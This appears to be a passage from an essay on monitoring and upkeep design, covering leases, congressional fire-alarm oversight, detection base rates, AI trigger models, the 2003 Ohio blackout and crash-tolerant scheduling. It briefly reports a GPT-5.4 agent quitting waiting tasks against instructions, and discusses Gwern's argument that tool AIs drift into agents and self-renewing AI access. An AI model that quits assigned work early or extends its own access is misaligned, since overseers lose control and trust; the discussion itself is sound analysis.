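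Even short leases avoid most of the traffic between a computer and the server. A computer that reads a file R times a second requests a lease on the first read and can then make about R × t more reads without contacting the server during a lease of t seconds. The renewal traffic is therefore about 1/(1 + R × t) of what it would be if the computer checked on every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a 10-second lease cuts the traffic to roughly a tenth. They compare this with the Andrew file system, which in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to announce changes. Because an announcement could get lost and no expiry time limited how long a stale copy stayed in use, Andrew's computers also had to check with the server every ten minutes that their copies were still good.

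A lease needs working clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may change a file while the holder still treats its copy as valid. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic. But nothing has to check the lease between uses, because the holder can compare the time with the expiry time before it reads the file. Checking at the moment of use reduces watching whenever a condition matters only then.

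The website certificate works the same way. A visitor's browser checks the expiry date on each visit, so an abandoned site's certificate stops being accepted without anyone acting. A lease like this removes the work of ending a permission, but anyone who wants to keep the permission must keep renewing it, which is why certificate renewal needed a scheduler in the first place.

Automatic renewal can undo the benefit of expiry. Gray and Cheriton point out that computers can renew leases early to avoid delays, but an idle computer will then keep renewing leases on files that nobody is reading. The same could happen with an AI responder. If its password expires after an hour, nobody has to remember to cancel it, but a script that renews the password every 50 minutes makes the access permanent in practice.

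### Waiting for complaints

People who depend on a condition often notice when it fails, so the person responsible could wait to hear from them. Political scientists have debated this approach since the 1980s, mostly over how the US Congress supervises government agencies.

A 1946 law requires congressional committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight* (2010). Critics who saw little sign of this concluded that Congress was neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress had chosen "fire alarm" oversight over "police patrol" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do and look for violations. In fire alarm oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency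 decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

McCubbins and Schwartz gave several reasons why legislators would prefer alarms. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time on decisions that harm nobody, and a small sample still misses many that do harm someone. Complaints lead them to the cases voters care about, and they can take credit for dealing with those. Laws are also often so vague that legislators can't recognise a violation until somebody objects. Outsiders therefore save legislators time and also supply a judgement that would be hard to write into a trigger condition.

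Watching still takes work, but citizens, interest groups and courts do much of it. Hall and Miler (2008) found that interest groups also subsidise legislators' response after an alarm. A group with money can therefore influence both which problems Congress hears about and which ones it pursues.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a system works. Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 article now in the Cato Institute's online archive, pointed out that hearings would be infrequent and superficial if Congress had no control over agencies, but also if its control were so effective that it rarely had to step in. The political scientist Joel Aberbach counted 782 House oversight hearings in the first half of 1983 and 287 in the first half of 1997, excluding those of the appropriations committees, according to Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out*. That drop of almost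 two thirds could reflect either less to complain about or less interest in complaints. Hearings may also be a poor measure of oversight, since *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

The most serious objection to doing without a standing watcher is that some harms have no organised victim. People can't complain about harm they don't know about, and they seldom bother if each of them loses only a little. Secret intelligence programmes are the clearest case. According to a Newsweek commentary, nobody can rally public outrage against waste in a secret programme, so intense scrutiny comes only after a major scandal. Johnson (2004), in *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies*, concluded that Congress failed to hold these agencies to account during the Cold War, contrary to what recent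 theories of oversight would suggest.

Defenders of fire alarms can point out that patrols also miss hidden harm unless they happen to look in the right place, though a patrol has some chance of finding a harm that nobody will ever report. They can also propose that an inspector or a public-interest group speak for the silent victims. I think this is the better reply, but it requires paying someone to watch.

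*Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight significantly affects agencies even though Congress is poorly designed for it. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* says that decades of research have not settled the wider debate about whether legislatures control agencies.

Complaints also need someone to receive them. Police forces in the United States moved towards answering calls during the twentieth century. *How the Public Became the Caller* traces how this let private callers decide which problems the police dealt with. The calls went through central call centres that had neither the authority nor the local knowledge to manage the demand properly. Callers now noticed the problems, but the call centres still had to be running all the time.

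Complaints would work better for some of the three computer jobs than for others. Visitors to a website with an expired certificate see a warning at once, and some will write to the owner. People who share a full disk find out when they can't save their work. Both reports can start a repair, but they come too late to prevent the failure. An intruder who copies files leaves the originals in place, so there may never be a complaint.

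### What still works after everyone leaves

A design has removed the watching if, once it is in place, every person, clock and program that could start an action could disappear and the condition would still hold for as long as anyone needs it. Otherwise, the design has only hidden the watching.

The oversized disk and the day's box of ice need no standing watcher, as long as the predictions behind them are right. Without a watcher, the lift stays safe, at least until its springs wear out, but it doesn't stay in service. The self-stabilizing network is watched by tests running on its own machines, and without them it keeps its correct values only until the next fault. Leases and complaints also need a watcher, because a lease can't lapse unless somebody has a clock, and a complaint does nothing unless somebody reads it.

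The disk and the box are counterexamples to the claim that all upkeep needs a standing part, because in both the need ends before any action is due. The ball in the bowl is also a counterexample, because it recovers without any action. When a condition needs repeated action and has no end date, none of these designs removes the watcher, though several make the watcher's work less frequent or give that work to someone else.

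## How simple can the watcher be?

When upkeep needs repeated action and has no end date, a watcher has to stay in place. Splitting up the work looks most attractive if that watcher can be very simple, such as a clock or a line of script. How simple it can be depends on the boundary between situations where work is due and those where it isn't. The watcher can be much simpler than both the responder and the system it watches, but it will make mistakes if it is simpler than that boundary.

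### A date, a number and a judgement

The boundary is a date for the website certificate and a number for the disk, so one comparison is enough for either. A better disk watcher would also calculate the rate of change from two readings, because a disk that is 85% full and gains 1% a week can wait, while one that gains 1% a minute will be full in 15 minutes.

Telling an intruder from a travelling employee on a network takes judgement. No single reading is enough, because the distinction depends on whose account it is, how the account is normally used and how it is used next.

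Designers can sometimes swap a hard boundary for an easier one. A rule that blocks every foreign login is as simple as the disk rule, but it locks out every employee traveling abroad. Designers can also change what they watch. If a company plants a decoy file that no employee has a reason to open, the watcher only has to check whether anyone opens it. This test raises few false alarms, but it misses every intruder who leaves the file alone.

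### What Ashby's law demands

In the 1950s Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), formulated a law about how much a regulator must be able to do. He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in, often measured as a logarithm. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reasoning. If a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, the result is two different outcomes, so the regulation is imperfect. To cancel every disturbance, the regulator needs at least as many counteractions as there are disturbances. In symbols,

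V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's actions, K is the variety that buffering absorbs without any action, and V(E) is the variety left over in whatever the regulator should keep steady.

Suppose 64 different faults can occur, each with its own repair. That is 6 bits of variety, since 64 is 2 to the power of 6. A regulator that can make only 8 repairs has 3 bits, which leaves at least 3 bits, or 8 different outcomes where the owner wanted one. If buffering absorbs 1 bit, as the ice in the medicine box absorbs some differences in outside temperature, at least 4 outcomes remain.

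The law applies to the watcher and responder together, so the watcher itself doesn't have to be complicated. It has only two outputs, "start" and "don't start". Once the responder is running, it can examine the system, work out which of the 64 faults has occurred and choose the repair. The responder can therefore provide almost all the variety of action and do most of the observation needed to choose an action.

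The watcher still has to make the first distinction, because a responder can't examine a situation until something starts it. If an intruder and a travelling employee look the same in the watcher's readings, the watcher will either start a responder for every traveller or ignore the intruder. A companion entry, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, states that the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform.

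Ashby's law sets a minimum for how much information the watcher must take in, but it doesn't limit how hard the watcher's test of that information may be. A chess position contains everything needed to determine who wins with perfect play, but working it out can take an enormous amount of calculation. Similarly, a network's records may contain clear evidence of an intrusion that only a capable model would recognise.

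Even when deciding whether work is needed takes judgement, a plain clock can serve as the watcher if it starts a capable responder every few minutes and leaves that decision to the responder. But the shorter the interval, the closer the responder comes to running all the time, which the split was supposed to avoid.

### Ten real events in a million

Most of a watcher's alarms can be false even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of which are real intrusions. The watcher detects 99% of the intrusions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other events. On an average day, it catches 9.9 intrusions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are real.

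Each alarm starts a responder. If an investigation takes ten minutes, 1,010 alarms a day need about 168 hours of work, so on average seven responders are running at any moment. Each responder is bounded, but together they are as permanent as the lasting agent they replaced. Their mistakes also add up. If responders wrongly lock an account after 1% of false alarms, ten employees lose access every day.

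Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. This watcher is right about 99.9% of events, but one that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case in which a small site has a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% would reduce that share only from 66% to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson expected the person receiving the alarms to learn to ignore them, since studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.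 An AI responder that starts each time without memories won't learn to ignore alarms, but each run still costs money.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm if the score is high enough. Suppose that the scores of ordinary events follow a bell curve, and the scores of intrusions follow another of the same width, far enough above the first to give the 99% and 0.1% in the example. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

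| False alarms a day | Intrusions caught, out of ten | Intrusions missed a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 47% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 88% |

Cutting false alarms from 1,000 a day to 10 raises misses from one every ten days to more than one a day. In practice the trade-off is probably worse, because few detectors are this accurate to begin with and intruders try to resemble ordinary users.

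The watcher can also wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on waiting times. It starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. If the watcher waits for a second signal about the same account, for instance, it can drop many chance alarms. But it can't drop false alarms with a lasting cause, such as an employee spending a fortnight abroad, and waiting gives a real intruder more time to work.

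### Nine triggers for a desktop assistant

When the decision takes judgement, the watcher has to decide well and still use little compute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, tested whether this requires a language model, using assistants that watch someone work at a computer and offer help unasked. After each event, such as opening a file or searching the web, a trigger decides whether to wake a language model to write a suggestion.

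They compared nine triggers. The simplest was a rule that looked up how often events with the same verb, such as "opened", had warranted help in the training data. Others used hand-picked features or a text classifier, and three used language models. Their own design was a small model that reads a graph. In the graph, each event is linked to the files, programs, websites and searches it involves. If someone edits the same script five times, the graph shows five events linked to one file. A language model reading a list of those events has to work out that they concern the same file.

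The main measure was AUC, the probability that a trigger gives a higher score to a randomly chosen event that needs help than to a randomly chosen event that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trigger | AUC | Time per event on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the verb | 0.585 | 0.0003 ms |
| Language model, 0.6 billion parameters, answers yes or no | 0.668 | 40 ms |
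| Language model, 8 billion parameters, answers yes or no | 0.644 | 79 ms |
| Language model, 0.6 billion parameters, writes a suggestion or nothing | 0.505 | 3,927 ms |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 11 ms |

The graph model has 1.16 million trainable parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than the language models. But it also relies on a text encoder with 109 million fixed parameters, which turns event descriptions into numbers and takes up most of the 11 milliseconds. So although the watcher is small, it is not as simple as a disk rule, and nobody could check it by reading it.

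The larger language model did slightly worse than the smaller one on this measure, so having the right structure in the input seems to have mattered more than model size. But Liu and colleagues tested no language model larger than 8 billion parameters as a separate trigger. In another comparison, 14 models, some much larger, decided for themselves when to make a suggestion. Adding the graph model, which also picked out relevant files, raised their scores by an average of 12.7 points out of 100, but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by only 2.8.

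The trigger was also far from selective. About 24% of the test events required help, but at its normal threshold the graph model fired on roughly 80% of all events. Waking the language model on every event, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average score only from 74.0 to 70.7.

Needing help is common in this test, and an AUC of 0.738 would be of little use for detecting rare events. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a watcher with that AUC and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would catch fewer than 2% of real events. The study is good evidence that a specialised model that takes little compute can beat a small general one at a fuzzy judgement, but it doesn't show that such a model can guard a network alone.

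### Sleeping and rechecking, or comparing snapshots

Another experiment kept the same AI agent and changed how it waited. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) imitates ten popular kinds of website, including email, calendars and share trading, and contains 100 tasks that depend on events the agent can't speed up. In one, the agent must report when a software project has 2,000 stars, and in another it must apply for any new job that mentions a certain skill. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds if it is still waiting when time runs out.

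One version of the agent had a tool that let it sleep for a chosen number of seconds, after which it had to look at the page again itself. The other had a tool called wait_for, to which it gave a condition in plain words and a time limit. The tool works like this:

1. It saves the text of the page.
2. Every second, it compares the current text with the saved text and lists the parts that have changed.
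3. It drops any changes that it has already put to the language model.
4. If there are new changes, it asks the model whether they meet the condition. It does this at most once every ten seconds, and each "no" lengthens that minimum gap, up to a minute.
5. It reloads the page after three minutes and then at longer intervals.
6. When time runs out, it reloads the page and asks the model about all the changes together.

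In runs of up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of the 100 tasks with wait_for and 56 with sleep. The median cost per task was $0.48 with wait_for and $4.65 with sleep. In the standard ten-minute runs, the costs were $0.23 and $1.17, so quadrupling the time roughly doubled the cost of wait_for and quadrupled that of sleep.

The logs help explain the gap. Agents with the sleep tool often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and each check of the page required another call to the model. GPT-5.4 also sometimes ended a task by reporting that the event hadn't happened yet, despite instructions to keep waiting. Of the 20 tasks without an event in the ten-minute runs, it succeeded on 14 with sleep and 19 with wait_for. A loop in ordinary code keeps checking until it meets its programmed stopping condition. Stronger models released since then may be less likely to stop early,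 but a method that calls the model at every check will still cost more the longer the wait.

In the 40-minute runs, the simple watcher had a slower median reaction time than sleep, at 54.8 seconds compared with 38.9. In the ten-minute runs, it completed 21 of the 42 tasks that required the agent to act along the way, compared with 25 for sleep. Some of these tasks depend on details that the open page doesn't show, such as a file attached inside a chat, so comparing page snapshots can't detect them.

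The algorithm can also miss brief events. If a share price dips below a limit for 30 seconds during the tool's one-minute wait, the tool never queries the model about the dip. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions stay true once met, and that most are objective, such as a count or a name, rather than something like "any urgent bug reports". Most of the tasks are therefore more like the disk than the network.

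### A cheap filter and a capable judge

The wait_for tool is a two-stage watcher. The first stage uses little compute and checks only whether anything has changed. It is the only stage that has to run all the time. The second stage is a capable model that runs only when the first passes something on. Each run of the second stage is a bounded task, because the model answers one question and stops.

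In the example with a million events a day, a capable judge that sees only the 1,010 alarms does about a thousandth of the work of one that reads everything. The judge can also look beyond the readings that set off the alarm. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests AI agents that each start from a single alert and search a live store of security records for evidence before deciding whether to escalate the alert.

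*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well language models could sort two sets of security alerts into real and false. Across both sets, GPT-5 correctly identified 52 of the 55 real alerts and all 80 false ones. A second-stage judge with that detection rate would keep about 9.4 of the 9.9 intrusions that the first stage caught. It is less certain how many false alarms would remain. Eighty correct rejections out of 80 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 4%, which would leave nearly 40 of the 1,000 false alarms a day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted 3 of the 30 false alerts in the smaller set, and that rate would leave 100 a day. Real alerts were also far more common in both sets than the 1% that a judge would face here.

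The second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms, but it can't recover the events that the first stage missed. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold. In the table above, going from 1,000 false alarms a day to 10,000 cuts the misses from one every ten days to one every hundred, but gives the judge ten times as much work. Even with a low threshold, the first stage catches a real event only if it looks at least slightly unusual by some measure that takes little compute. An intruder who does only what the account's owner would do goes undetected by the first stage at any sensible threshold, so the case never reaches the judge.

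The first stage can be a small model instead of a fixed rule. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters monitors the screen while a larger agent operates a computer. The small model answers a fixed set of questions about the screen, each with a probability. Fixed thresholds, as simple as the rule for the disk, then determine whether to interrupt the larger agent's reasoning, cancel an action whose target has disappeared, or wake the agent because the screen has settled.

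An AI agent can also write the rule and leave a simpler program to run it. *HiMe* (2026) describes a health assistant for people with wearable sensors. The agent turns the user's request into a statistical condition, which is checked continuously with very little computation and starts the full analysis only when it is met. In tests with four language models, this used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than running the same analysis on a fixed schedule. The share of planted anomalies found rose from 0% to 29% and from 69% to 89% for the two smaller models, but fell from 57% to 43% and from 58% to 52% for the two larger ones. These figures cover only cases where the trigger fired, so they seem to leave out anomalies that the trigger missed, which are the main risk of using a simple first stage.

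### The pull towards smarter watchers

Simple watchers tend to grow more complicated, as people add rules to catch intrusions like the ones they missed and exceptions to cut down on false alarms. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows on a small scale why this is tempting. It simulates a patrol that works through a routine at a series of checkpoints and must decide whether to break off when an alarm sounds elsewhere. A plain threshold rule did better than finishing the current step before responding. A rule that also considered whether the patrol could arrive in time and what would be lost by interrupting the routine did better still, and a learned policy beat both rules. The simulation is a toy, and the decision is partly the dispatcher's, but each improvement required a more complicated decision-maker.

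In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that this pull is hard to resist in general. In the essay, a tool AI only gives information, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern first argues on economic grounds that people want results more than advice, and that having a person approve each step slows everything down. If human checks take up half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

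Gwern's second argument is that agents also make better judgements than tools. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to think and what to find out next, while a tool has to work with what it gets. An agent should also never do worse than a tool, because it can do whatever a tool can by taking no action when action wouldn't help.

This applies fairly strongly to watchers. A fixed watcher receives the readings its designers chose. A watcher with more freedom could respond to an odd login by checking whether the employee has booked a flight, or by recording more detail from that machine for the next hour. This would give it the information that, by Ashby's law, it needs to tell the two cases apart. Bounded responders might add to the pressure to give the watcher more freedom. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a capable tool for the best plan to reach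 a goal, the best plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent. A responder asked how to prevent the next intrusion could reasonably recommend a permanent AI guard.

The claim that agents never do worse depends on the agent learning when not to act, a condition that Gwern states. In SentinelBench, GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool could wait for any length of time, but it kept checking and sometimes quit. The claim also ignores the computing time each decision takes, which matters a great deal for a part that never stops. At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured, the graph model would need about three hours to process a million events. The language model that writes out a suggestion would need 45 days, so keeping up with a million events a day would take about 45 servers running in parallel.

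Better and cheaper models will weaken both points. Gwern could also answer that in the more successful arrangement, the agent itself chose the condition and the time limit, which makes wait_for an example of a capable agent making good use of a simple tool. (Letting agents choose when they wake has risks of its own.)

A stronger reply is that a watcher can have good judgement without being a lasting agent. Even if a frontier model examined every event, each examination could be a bounded task, and only the loop that passes events along would have to last. That loop could stay simple enough for engineers to prove things about it. But an intrusion that unfolds over several weeks may look harmless in every single event, so the model needs a record of what earlier checks found, and something has to decide what goes into that record and what to look at next. The more of those decisions the model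 makes, the more the series of checks behaves like one lasting agent. Checking a certificate creates no pressure towards such an agent, because a cleverer watcher can't improve on comparing two dates, and checking a disk creates very little. Watching a network will create that pressure for as long as cleverer watchers catch intruders that simpler ones miss.

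## What happens when the watcher itself fails?

A watcher can misclassify a reading, or it can stop running. A scheduler may crash, a program may freeze halfway through a reading, or someone may switch a monitor off during repairs and forget to switch it back on. No responder then starts, so from outside this silent failure looks the same as a day when nothing needs doing.

The watcher is more likely than a responder to fail unnoticed. If a responder crashes while clearing a disk, the disk is still too full at the next check, so the watcher starts another responder. Nothing in the basic split detects a failed watcher and replaces it. A lasting agent can also stop unnoticed, but the owners of a split system expect long stretches without activity, so they have less reason to investigate one.

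### The arithmetic of hidden failures

Engineers who design fire alarms and emergency shutdown systems have long dealt with this problem. Such a device does nothing most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing until a test or a fire. For a standing protective device of this kind, the standard approximation is

average unavailability = λT/2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The chance that the device fails between two tests is about λT. If it does fail, it fails halfway through the interval on average, so it is dead for half the interval. Multiplying the two gives λT/2, which is accurate as long as λT is small.

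If λ is 0.00001 per hour, the watcher fails about once every 11 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the watcher is not working about 4.4% of the time, an average of 16 days a year. Weekly tests reduce that to about 0.08%, or seven hours a year.

The dead time comes in long blocks, though. With yearly tests, the watcher runs without failing in about 11 years out of 12, and in the other year it is dead for six months on average. If work comes due ten times a year, the owner will typically miss no tasks for a decade and then miss about five in a row.

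The formula also assumes that a test finds every failure. Suppose weekly tests find nine failures in ten, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The failures the tests find add 0.08% dead time, and the hidden ones add 4.4%. The total is slightly higher than with one complete test a year, so testing thoroughly can reduce dead time more than testing often.

Tests can also take the watcher out of service. If each takes an hour, weekly tests make it unavailable 0.6% of the time, seven times as much as failures that stay hidden between tests. For a test that lasts τ hours, the total unavailability, λT/2 + τ/T, is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ), which here is about 19 days.

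A more worrying assumption is that the watcher's failures are unrelated to when it is needed. Software often fails under heavy load or on unusual input, which is also when there may be work for the watcher to do. An intruder may also disable the watcher before doing anything else.

### An afternoon without alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people in eight US states and Canada without electricity. The Register (2004) reported that one direct cause was a silent failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

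*August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm software failed. The software alerted operators when a piece of equipment changed state or a reading crossed a limit. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. Soon afterwards the program stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its memory buffers. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly correct readings, so operators could have monitored the grid by going through the many screens by hand, but they didn't know they had to. The Task Force noted that engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

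When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, including the alarm process, which was still frozen. The IT staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and didn't hear until 15:42 that they weren't.

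By then three major power lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down, the first at 15:05. In the control room, the paper on the chart recorders kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a power line that had briefly shut down. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A watcher that fails silently can therefore do more harm than no watcher, because people treat its silence as evidence against true reports.

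Meanwhile, the regional grid coordinator also had a silent failure. Around midday, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran a grid-analysis program every five minutes so that he or she could trace a fault. The analyst fixed the fault, forgot to switch the trigger back on, and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the program then failed because its record of one line was out of date. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

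Working alarms might not have been enough, since the trees were already too tall and FirstEnergy poorly understood how fragile its system was. But the operators would have learned of the first lost line and had about 40 minutes to respond. After that, according to the Task Force, only cutting off a large part of the demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout.

### Who tests the tests?

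A function that reported the alarm system's failure would have been a second watcher, and it could have failed unnoticed too. Regular tests have the same problem. A weekly test is itself triggered upkeep, so something has to keep checking whether a week has passed. If that part fails, the tests stop and T grows without limit. A watcher added to make sure the tests run could also fail unnoticed.

Each level of watching can make an undetected failure much less likely, so the top watcher doesn't need to be perfect. For example, a second, equally reliable watcher could check every hour on the one that was dead 4.4% of the time with yearly tests. People would test only the second watcher, once a year. The first watcher's failure would then stay hidden for long only if the second had already failed. This would reduce the average dead time to about (λT)²/6, or 0.13%, which is 11 hours a year.

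That result depends on the two watchers failing independently. If 5% of failures disable both, for instance because they share a power supply or a password, those failures alone cause a dead time of 0.22%. Adding more levels with the same weakness won't reduce it. FirstEnergy's backup server offered little protection because it inherited the primary server's fault.

Engineers therefore try to end the regress with something simple that has little in common with the parts below it. A common choice is a watchdog timer, a countdown circuit separate from the program it guards. The program has to reset the countdown regularly, say every second. If the countdown reaches zero, the circuit restarts the computer without having to work out what went wrong.

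A watchdog timer detects different failures depending on which part of the program resets it. In Ohio, some other process on the server could have kept resetting a timer while the alarms stayed frozen. A better design resets the timer only after the program has processed a reading and passed on the result. The restart also has to clear the fault, which the one at 15:08 didn't do. FirstEnergy and its supplier later determined that only a complete "cold" restart would have cleared it. The IT staff and the operators discussed a cold restart that afternoon but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer working tools until the restart finished.

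Another way to end the regress is to treat silence as a sign of failure. The watcher sends a message at fixed times even when it has no problem to report, such as "disk checked at 14:00, 62% full", and a receiver elsewhere raises an alarm if a message is missing. A crash, a power cut and a severed cable all produce the same alarm. The receiver needs only a clock and a list of expected messages. It must run continuously and can still fail, but one receiver can serve thousands of watchers, which makes it practical to test it well.

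The regular message should pass through as much of the system as possible. If FirstEnergy had sent a harmless test event through its system every ten minutes to trigger an alarm on the operators' screens, the operators would have noticed a missing alarm before 14:30. If the watcher has to use judgement, the test event also has to be hard to judge. A small model monitoring a network can send "still running" every minute for years while failing to recognise a new kind of intrusion. Staged intrusions test its judgement, but only on the kinds of intrusion that someone thought to stage.

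### Dead or only slow?

Engineers can have watchers check one another instead of adding more levels. If watchers A and B send each other regular messages, each can report the other's failure, and a failure goes unreported only if both fail. But if the connection between them breaks, each stops hearing from the other, just as it would after a crash, and both may treat themselves as the only one left.

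Waiting longer doesn't fully solve this. If B sends a message every ten seconds and the network always delivers it within ten more, A can safely declare B dead after a little over 20 seconds of silence. But some networks have no limit on how long a message may take, and on those networks any rule that detects crashes can also declare a working computer dead. To detect a crash, A must declare B dead after some period of silence, t. If B is alive but the network delays all its messages until t has passed, A receives exactly what it would have received if B had crashed, so it wrongly declares B dead.

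Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied what a group of computers can still do when their failure detectors make mistakes. Their failure detectors give each computer a list of others suspected of having crashed. The list can be wrong and can change. They classified detectors by completeness (whether crashed computers end up on the lists) and accuracy (whether working computers stay off them).

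The group had to agree on a single value, such as which computer is in charge. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that in a network without time limits, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement if even one computer may crash. Chandra and Toueg showed that even a poor detector makes agreement possible, as long as a majority of the computers keep working. Each crashed computer only has to be suspected permanently by some working computer eventually, and from some moment on, at least one working computer has to be free of suspicion. Nobody has to know when that moment comes. Until then, false suspicions can delay agreement, but they can't make two computers settle on different values.

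In practice, designers set a waiting time and accept some mistakes. Suppose a watcher sends a message every ten seconds and 1% of the messages arrive late. Raising an alarm after one late message would cause 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three in a row would reduce that to about one every four months, but detecting a real failure would take around 30 seconds. False alarms are more frequent on real networks, because congestion tends to delay several messages in a row.

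### A scheduler that survives crashes

Mistaking a slow watcher for a dead one matters most when the response is to start a replacement, because two schedulers may then start the same task. Google faced this problem with cron, one of the simplest schedulers in wide use. On a single computer, cron reads a list of commands and times and starts each command when its time comes. It doesn't track what happens next, and it only needs to keep the list through a restart. If the computer is off at noon, the noon job doesn't run. A variant called anacron also records when each job last started so that it can run missed jobs later, but it only handles jobs that run daily or less often.

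Google needed a version for whole datacentres. If one machine out of a thousand ran the scheduler and that machine failed, every scheduled job in the datacentre would stop. Davidovič, in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, describes the replacement, which works roughly like this:

1. Several copies of the scheduler run at once, normally three, in places that don't all depend on the same power unit. One copy is the leader and starts all the jobs. The others keep the same records.
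2. When a job is due, the leader informs the other copies that it is about to start that job for that scheduled time. It waits until a majority of the copies have the message. The copies use Paxos, a method of reaching agreement among computers that may crash.
3. The leader sends the requests that start the job. There may be several of them.
4. The leader reports to the other copies that the launch is complete.
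5. If the leader stops responding, the others detect this within seconds and elect a new one. They have to finish within a minute, because some jobs run every minute. A leader that loses its position must stop sending requests at once, since it may have been slow or cut off instead of dead.

The hardest case is when a leader fails between steps 2 and 4. The record shows the new leader that the launch began, but not whether the requests went out. Either the requests must be safe to repeat, or the new leader must be able to look up what happened. One solution is to name each launch in advance, so the new leader can look for those names and start whatever is missing.

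The name has to include the scheduled time. Suppose a short job starts, the leader crashes, and the job finishes before a new leader takes over. The new leader finds a completed job, but without the time it can't match that job to the scheduled launch, so it may start the job again.

The scheduler also depends on scheduled upkeep of its own records. Paxos keeps a log of every change, which would grow forever if the scheduler didn't regularly replace old entries with a summary of the current state. If all the summaries were lost, the scheduler would have to start again from nothing, so Google keeps copies in separate storage.

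The rule for starting a job is still a comparison with a clock. Nearly all the added complexity comes from ensuring that a crash doesn't stop the comparisons or cause a job to launch twice. A network watcher needs judgement, which is a different kind of complexity, and a designer may have to deal with both.

### Skipping a job or running it twice

No general rule can prevent both missed and repeated launches in every crash, so designers have to decide which is worse. A program that deletes unneeded data every five minutes can safely miss or repeat a run. But payroll must not miss its monthly run, and a newsletter must not go out twice. In doubtful cases, Google's scheduler skips the job, which Davidovič calls failing closed. The owner can usually still run a skipped job, but can't recall a newsletter already sent to thousands of people.

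But a skipped job fails silently, whereas readers will soon point out a newsletter sent twice. Google's choice to skip a job rather than risk running it twice is therefore sensible only if someone notices the skips. Davidovič tells job owners to monitor their own jobs, either through the scheduler's records or by independently checking the jobs' effects. Even with this elaborate scheduler, people make the last check. In 2026, people also stepped in when AI agents' scheduled jobs failed to fire, which happened often.

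Upkeep tasks are safer to repeat than newsletters, because a responder can check whether the intended result is already in place. A second responder sent to renew a certificate would find the new one and stop. For such tasks, running twice is usually a better risk than not running at all. The check is less reliable when two responders run at the same time, because both may find the disk too full and each order a larger one.

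### A certificate that expired unnoticed

Some designs don't need to detect a failed watcher because the system goes into a safe state without it. A lift brake held shut by springs works this way. A device that inspects network traffic could do the same by blocking whatever it can't inspect, but the one at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, let that traffic through.

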